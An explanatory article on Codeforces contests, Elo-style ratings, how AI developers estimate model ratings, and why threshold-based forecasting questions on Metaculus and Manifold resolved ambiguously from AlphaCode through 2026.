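# Why Codeforces-rating thresholds stopped being informative targets for AI forecasts

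## Programming contests, ratings and forecasting questions

In competitive programming, contestants write short programs to solve a set of puzzles within a time limit. Each puzzle specifies exactly what input the program will get and what output it must print, and a server runs every submission to mark it. Codeforces is one of the largest competitive programming sites. A group of competitors from Saratov State University in Russia, led by Mike Mirzayanov, launched it in 2009. Its first round, in February 2010, had 175 participants, and by 2024 the site had about 1.7 million registered accounts. It holds a contest roughly once a week and gives each contestant a number, the Codeforces rating, that rises and falls with their results.

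From 2022 on, AI developers used Codeforces ratings to report how well their systems write code. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gave AlphaCode an estimated rating of 1238. Three years later, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) reported 2724 for an early version of o3. Forecasters meanwhile wrote public questions about when an AI would reach a given rating or win a contest, partly hoping to learn how soon AI would change ordinary software work. Judging whether ratings can help predict that requires knowing what contestants do and how ratings are calculated.

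### What happens in a contest

Mirzayanov set out the formal rules of Codeforces more than a decade ago. By default a round lasts two hours and has five problems, though organisers may change both. Recent rounds have had more problems. *CODEELO* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 contests from May to November 2024, which averaged between 6.5 and 9.1 problems, depending on the division.

All the problem statements become available at the same time. A solution is a single source file of at most 64 kilobytes. The program reads its input and prints its answer, and may not access the network or start other programs. Contestants may consult books, their own notes and the internet, but may not paste in other people's code or discuss the problems with anyone.

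Each problem has time and memory limits that apply to every test. During the round, the server runs each submission on a few "pretests" and immediately reports the result. If the program fails, the contestant sees the number of the failed test and a verdict such as "wrong answer" or "time limit exceeded". Contestants who lock a solution, giving up the right to change it, can read other solutions in their virtual room and earn 100 points for each successful "hack", an input that breaks someone else's solution. After the round, the server runs the surviving solutions on the main set of tests, which contestants have not seen, and a program earns points only if it passes all of them.

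Scores also depend on speed and failed attempts. A problem loses 1/250 of its opening value per minute, and each earlier attempt deducts 50 points, down to a floor of 30% of the opening value. Someone who solves a 1,000-point problem after 30 minutes, on the third try, gets 1000 − 120 − 100 = 780 points. Scoring varies between types of round, but Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Elo Lies* that if two people solve the same number of problems, the one who took less time and had fewer failed attempts places higher.

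Organisers also sort rounds into divisions so that beginners do not face the hardest problems. Div. 1 admits contestants rated 1900 and above, Div. 2 those rated up to 2100, Div. 3 up to 1600 and Div. 4 up to 1400. Some combined rounds admit everyone. Problems have difficulty ratings on the same scale as contestants. A contestant rated 1500 has a 50% chance of solving a problem rated 1500 on first seeing it, and Codeforces calculates problem ratings from contestants' results. In Quan and colleagues' collection, the average problem rating was 2533 in Div. 1 and 1276 in Div. 4.

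### One problem, from statement to accepted program

Li and colleagues reprint a problem called "Backspace", with a difficulty rating of 1500, a time limit of two seconds and a memory limit of 256 megabytes. The program receives two strings of lowercase letters, *s* and *t*. A person types *s* one letter at a time, but can press Backspace instead of typing any given letter. Backspace deletes the last remaining letter, or does nothing if there is none. The program must print YES if the result can be *t*, and NO otherwise. For example, if *s* is "ababa", the answer is YES when *t* is "ba" and NO when *t* is "bb". An input file can contain up to 100,000 such pairs, with a combined length of at most 200,000 letters.

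Trying every combination of typing and Backspace would exceed the time limit, because a string of *n* letters has 2ⁿ combinations. That is over a trillion for *n* = 40, and here *n* can be 100,000. The problem becomes tractable when both strings are read from the end. If the typist types the last letter of *s*, no later Backspace can delete it, so it must equal the last letter of *t*.

- If the two last letters match, keep the letter and move one step back in both strings.
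- If they differ, the typist must have pressed Backspace there, which also removes the letter before it, so move two steps back in *s* and stay put in *t*.
- If every letter of *t* has found its match, print YES. Any letters left at the start of *s* do no harm, since Backspace on an empty line deletes nothing.
- If *s* runs out first, print NO.

For "ababa" and "bb", the final *a* does not match *b*, so the method drops two characters, leaving "aba". The final *a* again does not match, which leaves "a". That does not match either, and no characters of *s* remain. The method reads each string once, so its running time grows in proportion to their length. AlphaCode's correct solution, 26 lines of Python, uses this method.

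The problem statement contains everything the solver needs, with no earlier code to read and no user to ask. Once the solver thinks of working backwards, writing the code takes minutes.

### One issue from SWE-bench Verified

Unlike contest programming, most ordinary software work happens in a repository, the collection of files that makes up an existing project, and begins when a user reports that something is broken. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 such reports from twelve open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The AI receives each report with the repository as it stood before the repair, and must write a patch, a set of edits to the files. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), graders then run two groups of tests that the AI has not seen. The first group fails on the old code and should pass after a proper repair. The second already passes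 and must keep passing, which checks that the patch has broken nothing else. To build the set, 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, with three developers to a task, and threw out 68.3% of them, mostly for vague descriptions or unfair tests.

OpenAI reproduces one task from sympy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. A user reports that the function `kernS`, given the text "(2*x)/(x-1)", crashes with the message that `kern` was "referenced before assignment". The report is a few lines long and doesn't describe how the function should work internally. The solver has to find the function among sympy's files, work out why this input reaches a line that uses `kern` before it is assigned a value, and fix the bug without breaking inputs that already work. The hidden test checks that `kernS` returns the expression 2x/(x−1).

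Repository-level tasks are difficult because the solver has to find their way through code that other people wrote, not because they need a clever algorithm or have a two-second limit. However, SWE-bench Verified does not represent software engineering as a whole. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the developers who checked the tasks estimated that an experienced engineer would need under 15 minutes for 39% of them and under an hour for another 52%. The original fixes changed an average of 5 lines in the first group and 14 in the second. These are small bug fixes with clear descriptions, but they are still repository-level tasks, unlike "Backspace".

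### The rating

The Codeforces rating adapts the Elo system, which chess players use, to contests with thousands of entrants. In his 2010 post on the subject MikeMirzayanov defined it by what it predicts: the chance that one person will finish above another. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Equal ratings give P = 1/2. For a lead of 400 points the exponent is −1, so P = 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%; Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* gives this as odds of ten to one. A lead of 200 gives about 76%. P depends only on the difference in ratings, so it is the same for 1400 against 1000 as for 3000 against 2600.

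Before adjusting a contestant's rating, Codeforces calculates their expected place by adding 1 to the sum of every other entrant's chance of finishing ahead of them. For example, if someone rated 1500 competes against three others rated 1100, 1500 and 1900, the others' chances of finishing ahead are 0.09, 0.5 and 0.91. These sum to 1.5, so the expected place is 2.5. First place would raise the contestant's rating and fourth would lower it, with a larger change the further the result is from the expected place. Points affect ratings only by determining the final standings. A rating therefore reflects how someone placed relative to the other entrants and does not directly measure the quality of their code.

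Codeforces assigns titles to rating ranges. The right-hand column below shows how many rated users fall below each range, based on ratings that Quan and colleagues collected in November 2024.

| Title | Rating | Users below this range |
|---|---|---|
| Newbie | up to 1199 | – |
| Pupil | 1200–1399 | 58–59% |
| Specialist | 1400–1599 | 77–78% |
| Expert | 1600–1899 | 89–90% |
| Candidate Master | 1900–2099 | 96–97% |
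| Master | 2100–2299 | 98–99% |
| International Master | 2300–2399 | over 99% |
| Grandmaster | 2400–2599 | over 99% |
| International Grandmaster | 2600–2999 | over 99% |
| Legendary Grandmaster | 3000–3999 | over 99% |

The very few people who have passed 4000 got their own user names as titles.

### Percentiles, and of whom

A percentile is the share of a group with lower ratings, so it means little unless the group is known. Percentiles also hide large differences among top contestants. Contestants rated 2300 and 3500 are both above the 99th percentile, yet the rating formula implies odds of a thousand to one that the stronger would finish ahead.

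AlphaCode's standing depended heavily on the comparison group. Over ten simulated contests it placed, on average, in the top 54.3% of entrants, a little below the middle. The same results gave it a rating higher than 72% of users who had entered at least one contest in the previous six months. Li and colleagues suggest that strong contestants enter more often than weak ones, so the field in a given contest is stronger than the pool of active users.

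Counting every rated user changes the percentile again. OpenAI put a rating of 808 at the 11th percentile, but it is at the 31st in Quan and colleagues' table. The two sources differ little at a rating of 1258 (62nd and 63rd). Part of the gap at the lower rating may come from people who tried the site once. About one in seven ratings in Quan and colleagues' table is 437 or lower, and users commenting under Mirzayanov's post mention ratings of 423 and 443 after a first contest. Dropping everyone at 478 or below, about 15% of the list, would move 808 from the 31st percentile to about the 19th, still about 8 points above OpenAI's figure.

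Many registered accounts have no rating because their owners never competed. None of these groups represents programmers in general. Li and colleagues describe people who enter contests as "a self-selected subset of all programmers".

### Forecasting questions

A forecasting question concerns a future event and is worded precisely enough that someone can later declare the answer. Some questions call for a probability and others for a date. On Metaculus, a site that scores its members' forecasts for accuracy, *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (RyanBeck, 2024) drew 489 forecasters, who together gave it about 1%; it resolved No. Another Metaculus question was about the date on which an AI would solve over 80% of competition-level coding problems on its first try. At one point, the group forecast from 141 members was 26 May 2027, with a range from September 2025 to February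 2030. These group forecasts are community medians, meaning the middle forecast after recent ones are given more weight, so a few extreme guesses have little effect. On Manifold, users bet play money on an outcome, and the market price serves as the probability.

Whoever resolves a forecasting question follows its resolution criteria, the written rules for what counts, so these matter more than the title. The words "win a coding contest on Codeforces" leave unclear whether first place in a Div. 4 round would count, whether the AI must compete live or may replay an old contest, and whose report would be sufficient.

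The outcomes people care about are often too vague or too slow for such rules. "AI transforms software engineering", for example, has no obvious date on which it becomes true. So question writers pick a proxy, a measurable event that they hope is correlated with the outcome. If the correlation is strong enough, the question is an informative target, meaning that its answer should noticeably change a reasonable person's forecast of the outcome.

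Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI will have a large effect on software work within some period. If an AI is 90% likely to reach an elite contest rating in worlds where that effect comes and 30% likely in the others, learning that one has reached it should raise the forecast to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.21), or about 56%. If those probabilities are instead 90% and 80%, the same achievement should raise the forecast only to about 33%.

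In 2021 and 2022 there were good reasons to expect contests to be an informative target. Grading was automatic, and OpenAI was still recommending contest problems in 2025 as "objectively gradable". Grading was also strict, because Codeforces problems come with extensive hidden tests. Li and colleagues found that earlier sets of programming exercises had too few tests, and 30% to 60% of the programs that passed were wrong. The rating also allowed comparison with people, which the percentage of exercises solved does not. Finally, each contest has newly written problems, so a model trained beforehand should not have seen them.

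Contest problems also left plenty of room to improve, since earlier language models had solved only a few percent of them. They were clearly closer to real programming than the usual tests of the time, in which a model turned a one-line description into a short function. Li and colleagues went further and called contests "a meaningful benchmark for many aspects of intelligence". Forecasters had fewer options for questions about repairing existing code, because the original SWE-bench dates from October 2023.

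## How a Codeforces rating is assigned to an AI model

Codeforces recalculates a person's rating after every rated round. AlphaCode's 1238 and o3's 2724 are instead estimates by the companies that built them. Each company ran its model on past contests, worked out where the results would have placed among the human entrants, and calculated a rating from that. Whoever runs this method must decide, for example, how many programs the model may submit and how quickly it is assumed to have written them, and some of these decisions can change the rating by hundreds of points.

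### From a place in the standings to a rating

Codeforces calculates each contestant's expected place from the contestants' known ratings. A model's rating can be estimated by reversing this calculation. Quan and colleagues have the model attempt every problem in a finished contest, score it under the contest's rules and insert it into the final standings. Then they find the rating at which a contestant would be expected to finish in that place.

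Suppose the human entrants are three people rated 1500, 1900 and 2300, and the model finishes behind exactly one of them. For any trial rating r, the rating formula gives each person's chance of finishing ahead of a contestant rated r. The sum of the three chances is the number of people expected to finish ahead of that contestant, and the model's rating is the r that makes this sum equal 1. The sum falls as r rises, so a computer can find the rating by trying a value and adjusting it up or down.

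| Trial rating r | Chance that 2300 finishes ahead | Chance that 1900 does | Chance that 1500 does | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 1.50 |
| 2300 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| 2100 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 2200 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| 2110 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 1.01 |

The model's estimated rating is therefore roughly 2110. Losing to the person rated 1500 would give the same estimate as losing to the person rated 2300, because the calculation depends on how many people finished ahead of the model, not on which ones.

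The method can't give a finite rating to a model that finishes first, because nobody is ahead of it and the sum would have to be zero. Quan and colleagues print their equation with the model's place on the left-hand side, where the official calculation would have the number of people ahead. Their version gives the winner a finite rating, but it would change the toy result to about 1690. In a field of thousands, the two versions differ by a few points at hundredth place and by 40 or more at fifth, so the difference matters only for models near the top of the standings.

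A single contest gives a very rough estimate of a model's rating. For most of the models Quan and colleagues tested, the standard deviation between contests was 300 to 500 points, because weak models solve so few problems that solving one more raises their rating a lot. Averaging over all the contests cut the standard deviation of the final rating to around 50 points. With the same spread, an average over twelve contests would still have a standard deviation of about 90 to 140 points.

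### OpenAI's protocol for o3

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, which OpenAI published in February 2025, explains in an appendix how the company calculated o3's rating of 2724. The test set consists of 12 contests held from 23 December 2023 to 30 August 2024, all after the cutoff date for o3's training data. OpenAI calls them Division 1 contests, but eight of them also contain beginners' problems rated 800 or 900, as combined rounds do. The company left out one contest because it included an interactive problem, in which the program exchanges messages with the judge, and this was inconvenient to grade.

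For each problem, o3 wrote 1,162 complete programs. A learned scoring function ranked them, and OpenAI ran the ten best against the full set of tests. The problem counted as solved if any of the ten passed. A human contestant whose program passes the pretests but fails the main tests gets no credit for the problem, whereas o3 could go on to its next submission. OpenAI says that pretests in Division 1 are usually strong and that o3 rarely needed many attempts. Its results support the second point, since o3 solved 73 of the 102 problems, 62 of them with its first submission.

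The ranking step did more for the rating. Problem 1916E, with a difficulty rating of 2300, shows how. Only 6 of the 1,162 programs were correct, or about 0.5%. The chance that ten programs picked at random include at least one correct one is

1 − (1 − 6/1162)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05.

This quantity is called pass@10. More generally, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k submissions is correct. Pass@10 was only 5% on 1916E, but the scoring function ranked a correct program first, so the problem counts as solved with no failed attempts. The ranking did not always find a correct program. On problem 2002F2, all ten submissions failed even though 7 of the 1,162 programs were correct, one more than on 1916E.

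Based on the sum of pass@10 over all 102 problems, ten random submissions per problem would have solved about 62 of them, compared with 73 with ranking. The 2724 rating therefore describes o3 combined with more than a thousand attempts per problem and a good way of choosing among them. The paper measures this effect directly for o1-ioi, a model OpenAI had trained further on programming problems. The model alone had an estimated rating of 1807. Discarding every program that failed the example tests in the problem statement raised it to 2092, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2214.

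A model's rating also depends on how quickly it is assumed to answer, because points fall with every minute. Under the standard rules, a 3,000-point problem is worth 2,988 points after one minute and 1,920 after ninety. A model that answered at once would therefore score over a thousand points more than someone who took ninety minutes, a difference as large as the value of an easier problem. For each problem o3 solved, OpenAI more modestly gave it the median score of the contestants who had solved that problem with the same number of failed attempts. OpenAI says o3's real thinking times would have given a higher rating, provided that enough processors were available to generate all the samples at once.

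OpenAI then placed o3 in the standings of each contest and chose the rating that made the observed places most likely. For one contest, this amounts to the search in the toy example. If every human entrant counts as a separate match that the model either won or lost, the likelihood is highest at the rating where the expected number of wins equals the actual number. Across several contests, OpenAI averaged the results so that contests with more entrants did not count for more, and chose the rating at which better and worse results than expected balanced out. The formula in the paper lacks the "1 +" in its denominator, which must be a misprint, because without it two equally rated contestants would each be certain to beat the other. As a check, OpenAI applied the method to people and recovered their known ratings.

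### Google's protocol and an outside test

Google's method for Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of its Gemini 3 model for hard reasoning problems, is very different from this. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) describes it in two sentences. The test set was the 222 problems rated above 1500 from all Codeforces contests between April and October 2025. The problem ratings come from clist.by, a separate site, and the model had one attempt at each problem. That is much stricter than ten attempts, but it limits only submissions, not the computation used for each.

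The document gives no formula for turning the results into a rating. The test set omits the easier problems, so the model never completed a whole contest, and its points alone would not place it in the standings. Google DeepMind may have credited it with the easy problems or calculated the rating from problem difficulties without using the standings. It also calculated the Codeforces figures for its competitors' models, so all the numbers in the comparison come from one developer. It left out OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on its highest setting because the connection kept timing out.

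A rating can be calculated from problem difficulties alone. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) did this for twenty models, with medallists from programming olympiads analysing the problems. The method applies the usual rating formula but treats each problem as an opponent whose rating is its difficulty. The estimate is the rating that best fits the model's record of solved and unsolved problems, given a mild initial assumption about where ratings usually lie. The method doesn't use human standings, so speed has no effect. The paper estimates that assuming instant typing gives a model an advantage of 200 to 300 points.

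On this measure o4-mini-high, a small OpenAI reasoning model on its highest effort setting, had a rating of 2116 with one attempt per problem and no tools. OpenAI had reported 2719 for o4-mini with several attempts and a terminal. A terminal lets a model run its code before submitting it, so it can fix compilation errors and test the examples in the problem statement. It can also write a slow but obviously correct program and compare the two programs' answers on thousands of small inputs. Without a terminal, o4-mini-high made an unusually large number of compilation errors, perhaps because it had learned to rely on a compiler during training.

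*LiveCodeBench Pro* tries to divide the 603-point gap between extra attempts and tools. On the medium setting, o4-mini rose from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten. The paper attributes the remaining gap to 2719, almost 400 points, largely to tools. This is a conjecture, and the comparison is weak. With a single attempt, the high setting scored 323 points above the medium one, so the higher setting alone might explain much of the remainder. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues stopped at three attempts on the high setting because each pass through the problems cost about $200 and the model's very long answers made it unstable. The two ratings also come from different problems and different formulas. Extra attempts clearly help a great deal, but the share of the gap due to tools is unknown.

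A model's rating also depends on when the contests were held. Over successive contests, o4-mini-high's rating fell from a peak above 2300 to around 1900, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by nearly 600 points to near 1400. *LiveCodeBench Pro* suggests that problem setters may have begun to write problems that exploit the weaknesses of current models, to make cheating harder, or that contest styles changed. Some of the older problems may also have been in the models' training data.

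### How far the settings move the rating

In *When Elo Lies* (February 2026), Zheng and colleagues tested how much such choices matter. They collected 79 contests from February to September 2025 and kept 37, with 260 problems, for which they could build reliable answer checkers. Codeforces does not release its hidden tests, so they had language models write 13,691 new ones. They tested five models: DeepSeek v3.1, Qwen3 235B, MiniMax-M2, Kimi K2 and o4-mini. Each experiment used only eight of the 37 contests, two from each division.

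Zheng and colleagues first tested the effect of submission order. When a model writes several programs for a problem and one is correct, the score depends on how many wrong ones are submitted before it. They compared the best case, in which the correct program is submitted first, with the worst, in which all the wrong ones are. The largest difference was 394 points, for Qwen3 in one Div. 2 round, but differences that large were rare. For DeepSeek v3.1, the average difference was 17 points with three programs per problem and 70 with nine. The effect therefore matters most for protocols that allow many submissions.

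A model's average rating differed by up to 1,122 points between divisions. DeepSeek v3.1 averaged 2070 in Div. 2 and 948 in Div. 4. Kimi K2 did best in Div. 1, at about 2390, and averaged about 1500 in Div. 4. Quan and colleagues had also found large gaps, but in a different pattern: OpenAI's o1-mini had an estimated rating of 1906 in Div. 3 and 1197 in combined rounds. No fixed correction for division would therefore work for all models. Some of the 1,122 points must be noise, because each average covers just two contests, and DeepSeek's results in two rounds of the same division differed by as much as 344 points.

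Language models give different answers each time they run, so Zheng and colleagues also ran every model three times on the same eight contests. MiniMax-M2's average ratings were 1832, 1503 and 1483, a range of 349 points, while Kimi K2's stayed within 29 points. In one Div. 1 contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, and the two ratings differed by 1,348 points. These numbers come from small samples and from tests that may let some wrong programs through. An average over many contests need not be off by a thousand points, but a rating reported without a description of the contests, the number of runs and the submission rules could be wrong by several hundred.

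DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has received several different ratings. *When Elo Lies* notes that the company's first report gave it 2,029 and a later one gave the same version 1,530, a drop of two Codeforces titles, from Candidate Master to Specialist. By the rating formula, a contestant rated 2,029 would finish ahead of one rated 1,530 about 18 times out of 19. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, which allowed one attempt and no tools, rated DeepSeek-R1 at 1,442.

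Even with the contests and the formula fixed, a rating depends on whether it is assigned to a model alone or to a system built around it. *Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) estimated ratings for three models over twelve past rounds by inserting them into the standings. On their own, the models levelled off between 2700 and 2850. The same models reached 3000 or more inside a system of four cooperating agents, which plan a solution, write it, build tests for it and try to break it with difficult inputs. A question about whether "a model" will reach 3000 would therefore resolve differently depending on whether such a system counts. The paper also says that the contests postdate the models' training, but their round numbers, 952 to 963, place them in the middle of 2024, well before the tested models were released.

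### Whether a model can hold an official rating

A live account would avoid most of these choices, since Codeforces would supply the problems, the tests, the clock and the rating formula. But on 14 September 2024, *Rule Restricting the Use of AI* (MikeMirzayanov, 2024) prohibited contestants from using AI systems to solve problems during contests. The rule applies to everyone in a rated round, including people who take part out of competition. Contestants may use AI to translate a problem statement, but not to summarise or interpret it, and may use code completion for syntax and minor suggestions. They may not give an AI any part of the statement to obtain a solution, or ask it to find the error after a rejected submission.

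An account operated by a model would break the rule, so a model cannot properly earn an official rating. Someone might run such an account secretly. MikeMirzayanov wrote under his post that online competitions cannot strictly enforce all their rules, and the main evidence of cheating that the post describes is a match between two contestants' programs. But a rating obtained this way would be hard to verify, so a forecasting question could hardly rely on it. Weak enforcement also affects the estimates, because some people in recent standings may have used AI, and a model would then be compared partly with other models.

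The rule allows any use of AI outside contests, so developers can run models on finished rounds. Quan and colleagues explicitly restrict their benchmark to this use. This gives an estimated rating and does not change official ratings.

Some Codeforces users wanted AI ratings that outsiders could verify. On 21 December 2024, just after OpenAI announced a rating of 2727 for o3, the user di_z (2024) objected in *Petition* that nobody outside the company had verified the claim or knew which problems the model had solved. The petition asked for special AI accounts that would compete in live rounds without affecting human ratings. An OpenAI engineer would paste in the problem statements, submit the model's code and later publish a screen recording. Such accounts would require an exception to the September rule. MikeMirzayanov had promised to adapt that rule as the technology developed, so anyone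 writing a question about live results would need to check which version is in force.

### What a threshold question has to specify

"Will an AI reach a Codeforces rating of 2700?" is not decidable as it stands. By OpenAI's account o4-mini had passed that mark in 2025, while an outside test put the same model, on its highest setting, about 600 points below it. Resolution criteria that two people would apply in the same way need to settle at least these points:

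- Whether the developer's own estimate is enough, or an independent group must reproduce it, or only a live account with Codeforces' permission counts.
- Which contests count, by date and division, and how many there must be. They should be complete rounds from after the training cutoff. If the standard deviation of the final figure is around 100 points, a result of 2724 cannot settle with any confidence whether the true rating exceeds 2700.
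- What the entrant consists of. The criteria should say whether it may use a terminal, other agents or a ranking program, how many programs it may generate and submit for each problem, and whether there is a limit on cost.
- What submission time the entrant receives, whether instant, actual or the median of human solvers.
- Who judges the programs, which formula produces the rating, and how many runs the final figure averages.
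- For a percentile threshold, whether the comparison group is every rated user, recently active users or the entrants in the chosen contests.

A question that meets these conditions might ask whether, before a given date, an organisation other than the developer will publish an estimated rating of at least 3000 for an AI system. The estimate would have to be the average of three runs over all Div. 1 and combined rounds in the six months after the system's training cutoff. The system could use tools and make at most ten submissions per problem to the official judge. Its rating would have to come from its place in the standings, assuming it solved problems at the median speed of human solvers. This wording is clumsy, and few published estimates would qualify. A looser question will attract more forecasts, but whoever resolves it will have to choose among estimates that differ by hundreds of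 points.

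## How the forecasting questions resolved, from AlphaCode to 2026

Few questions about AI in programming contests had criteria as detailed as the example above. Most depended on whatever result a developer announced, so it helps to have the announcements in order. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* gives the figures for AlphaCode 2, o1 and o3. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* (2026) gives 3455 for that model, and a ForkLog news report, *DeepSeek unveils a rival to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini*, gives 3206 for DeepSeek. GrandCode, which a group called DeepReinforce built on the Chinese model Qwen 3.5, has no rating, but Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) claim in *GrandCode* that it took first place in three live rounds.

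| Date | System | Result on Codeforces | How the developer obtained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | AlphaCode | 1238; top 54.3% of entrants on average | Ten simulated contests |
| December 2023 | AlphaCode 2 | 85th percentile | Up to a million programs per problem, ten submissions |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 1258 | Simulated contests |
| September 2024 | o1 | 1673 | Simulated contests |
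| September 2024 | o1-ioi | 1807; later 2214 with full selection | Simulated contests |
| December 2024 | o3, as announced | 2727 | No list of problems |
| February 2025 | o3, in the paper | 2724 | 12 contests, ten submissions per problem |
| April 2025 | o4-mini | 2719 | Several attempts and a terminal |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 3455 | 222 problems, one attempt each |
| March 2026 | GrandCode | First in three live rounds | Ordinary user accounts |
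| 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | 3206 | The company's own figure |

AnotherWrapper (2026), a site that compares model prices, lists a rating of 3471 for V4.1-Flash, a newer DeepSeek model. That would be the highest rating so far, but the list mixes ratings with percentages, and only DeepSeek could confirm the number.

Published ratings rose by 1,469 points in the roughly three months between o1-preview and o3, then by 728 points in the fourteen months to Gemini 3 Deep Think. Differences in contests and submission rules may account for some of both gains. Li, Sun and colleagues ranked o3 175th in the world and Gemini 3 Deep Think 8th, while DeepSeek claimed 23rd place among active users for V4.

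Forecasters expected an AI to win an Olympiad gold medal later than it did, but traders predicting a rating guessed far too high. The resolution of some other questions depended more on the wording of their criteria than on what a model had done.

### Winning a Codeforces round

RyanBeck's question on whether an AI would win a Codeforces contest in 2024 opened on 1 January 2024 and resolved No on 5 January 2025. The final forecast was 0.8%, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.1% to 1%.

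Forecasters had been less certain earlier in the year. Metaculus gave the group a baseline score of 89.8, which is the average of 100 × (1 + log₂ p) over the life of the question, where p is the probability the group gave to the outcome that occurred. A constant forecast of about 93% would earn that score, so over the year the group had put roughly 7% on an AI win.

The answer was more likely No, even if a Div. 2 round counted. OpenAI announced o3's rating of 2727 only eleven days before the deadline. By the rating formula, someone rated 2727 finishes ahead of someone rated 2100, the top of Div. 2, about 97% of the time. But in a round with a hundred entrants rated 2100, an average of 2.6 of them would finish ahead of o3, so first place would not have been assured. Codeforces had also banned AI from live rounds in September.

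In March 2026, GrandCode's developers claimed the result that forecasters had almost ruled out for 2024. They report that it finished first in Rounds 1087, 1088 and 1089, held between 21 and 29 March, using the accounts averyjones1, yokeko and Vortex1. It solved every problem in all three rounds, and took 51 minutes of the two hours allowed in Round 1087.

GrandCode combines several models. One proposes conjectures about a problem and tests them on small cases, another writes the solutions, and a third condenses long chains of reasoning. A test generator looks for inputs that break a program before the system submits it. On hard problems, the system also keeps training during the contest, using the results of its own checks as feedback.

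Anyone resolving a question on this evidence would have to decide which rounds, scores and entries to count. Rounds 1087 and 1089 were Div. 2, so only Round 1088, a combined round, officially ranked GrandCode against the strongest humans. Li, Sun and colleagues also give two scores for each round. In Round 1088, separate submissions, each made as soon as a solution was ready, total 16,511 points. Submissions from a single account, held back until the human contestants had nearly finished, scored 15,008. The developers apparently waited because accounts suspected of using AI face removal, and those near the top of the standings get the closest scrutiny. The entries broke the site's rule, and only the developers' word supports the claim that an AI produced them.

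### Gold at the Olympiad in Informatics

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is an annual programming contest for school students. Each country sends up to four contestants, who get five hours to solve three problems on each of two days. Speed does not affect scores, and a program that solves only an easier version of a problem earns partial credit. Contestants may submit up to 50 solutions per problem. About one in twelve wins a gold medal.

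qumeric (2022) posted the question *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* on Metaculus in September 2022. Its criteria are preserved in a comment under Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI*, which also used them. The AI had to earn the equivalent of gold on the most recent IOI, with 50 submissions, five hours per set of three problems and no internet. It could use unlimited computing power but could not have seen the problems before, and the result had to be "reasonably verifiable".

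OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the 2024 contest under the same conditions as the students. The system generated 10,000 programs per problem, submitted 50 of them, and scored 213 points out of 600. That put it at the 49th percentile, and gold required about 360. Picking the 50 programs at random would have earned 156 points on average. If the contest had allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the system would have scored 362, just enough for gold.

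A few months later OpenAI ran a version of o3 on the same six problems. It generated 1,024 programs for each and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation, for a score of 395.64. This o3 was newer than the one with the 2724 rating, but OpenAI says its training data ended before the contest and a search of that data found none of the problems.

Metaculus resolved the question as 3 February 2025, almost ten months before the final group median of 28 November 2025. An earlier group forecast, with one fewer forecaster, had a median of 25 February 2026 and an interquartile range of March 2025 to October 2027, so it gave less than a 25% chance to a date as early as 3 February 2025.

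The error was ten months only if a retrospective test should count. The criteria required the AI to compete "well enough on an IOI test", so it did not have to enter the event, and o3 kept to the submission limit. But OpenAI ran the test itself after the contest, so the resolver had to trust its account of the conditions. The first live gold-level result came in August 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025), OpenAI's system competed in an online track with the usual limits on time and submissions, and only five of the 330 human contestants scored higher. A question that required a live result would have resolved about three and a half months before the median date.

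A deadline a few weeks earlier could also turn a Yes into a No. Manifold's question on whether an AI would win gold before 2025 attracted 245 traders and resolved No on 1 January, about five weeks before the date Metaculus chose. One trader had bought Yes at under 10% in November and early December 2024. After o3 was announced, the trader expected some members of the public to get access in time to run the test, but that did not happen. Manifold's version with a deadline one year later had 27 traders and resolved Yes on 18 April 2025. A commenter there complained that nobody on the site had noticed o3's result for a month.

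An AI system has since scored well above the IOI's gold threshold. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a system built from Nvidia's Nemotron models and tested during the 2026 contest, with the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students. It scored 535.4 points, against a gold threshold of 361.12. The best student, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). The system's score was reported by its developer.

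Results from a much smaller Nemotron model, with 30 billion parameters, show where such gains come from. Specialised training raised its score on the 2025 problems from 130 points to 291. A procedure that generates, checks and revises many programs added slightly more, bringing the score to 468, above that year's gold threshold of 438.3.

### Ratings near 4000

Manifold traders expected too high a rating. The market *Top score on codeforces by an AI model* was about the best rating at the end of 2025, and any reliable source counted, including announcements of unreleased models. On 5 April 2025, traders put about 2% on a rating below 3000 and 69% on 4000 or more, which rose to 72% a week later.

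Trading was very thin. The number of traders stayed at 28 that week, and total volume rose from 7,306 units of play money to 7,362. New members receive 1,000 units, so the total equalled the starting balances of about seven people. The 56 units traded during the week moved the price by three points.

Traders were probably extrapolating from o3. Another increase like the one from o1-preview to o3 would have put the next model above 4000. But no 2025 rating in the table is higher than 2724, and Google's 3455, published after the deadline, was 545 points short of 4000.

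A similar question, Manifold's *Will an AI model achieve superhuman ELO on Codeforces*, set the threshold at 3985, the best human rating at the end of 2024. An AI lab had to announce and verify a higher rating by the end of 2025. The price moved wildly:

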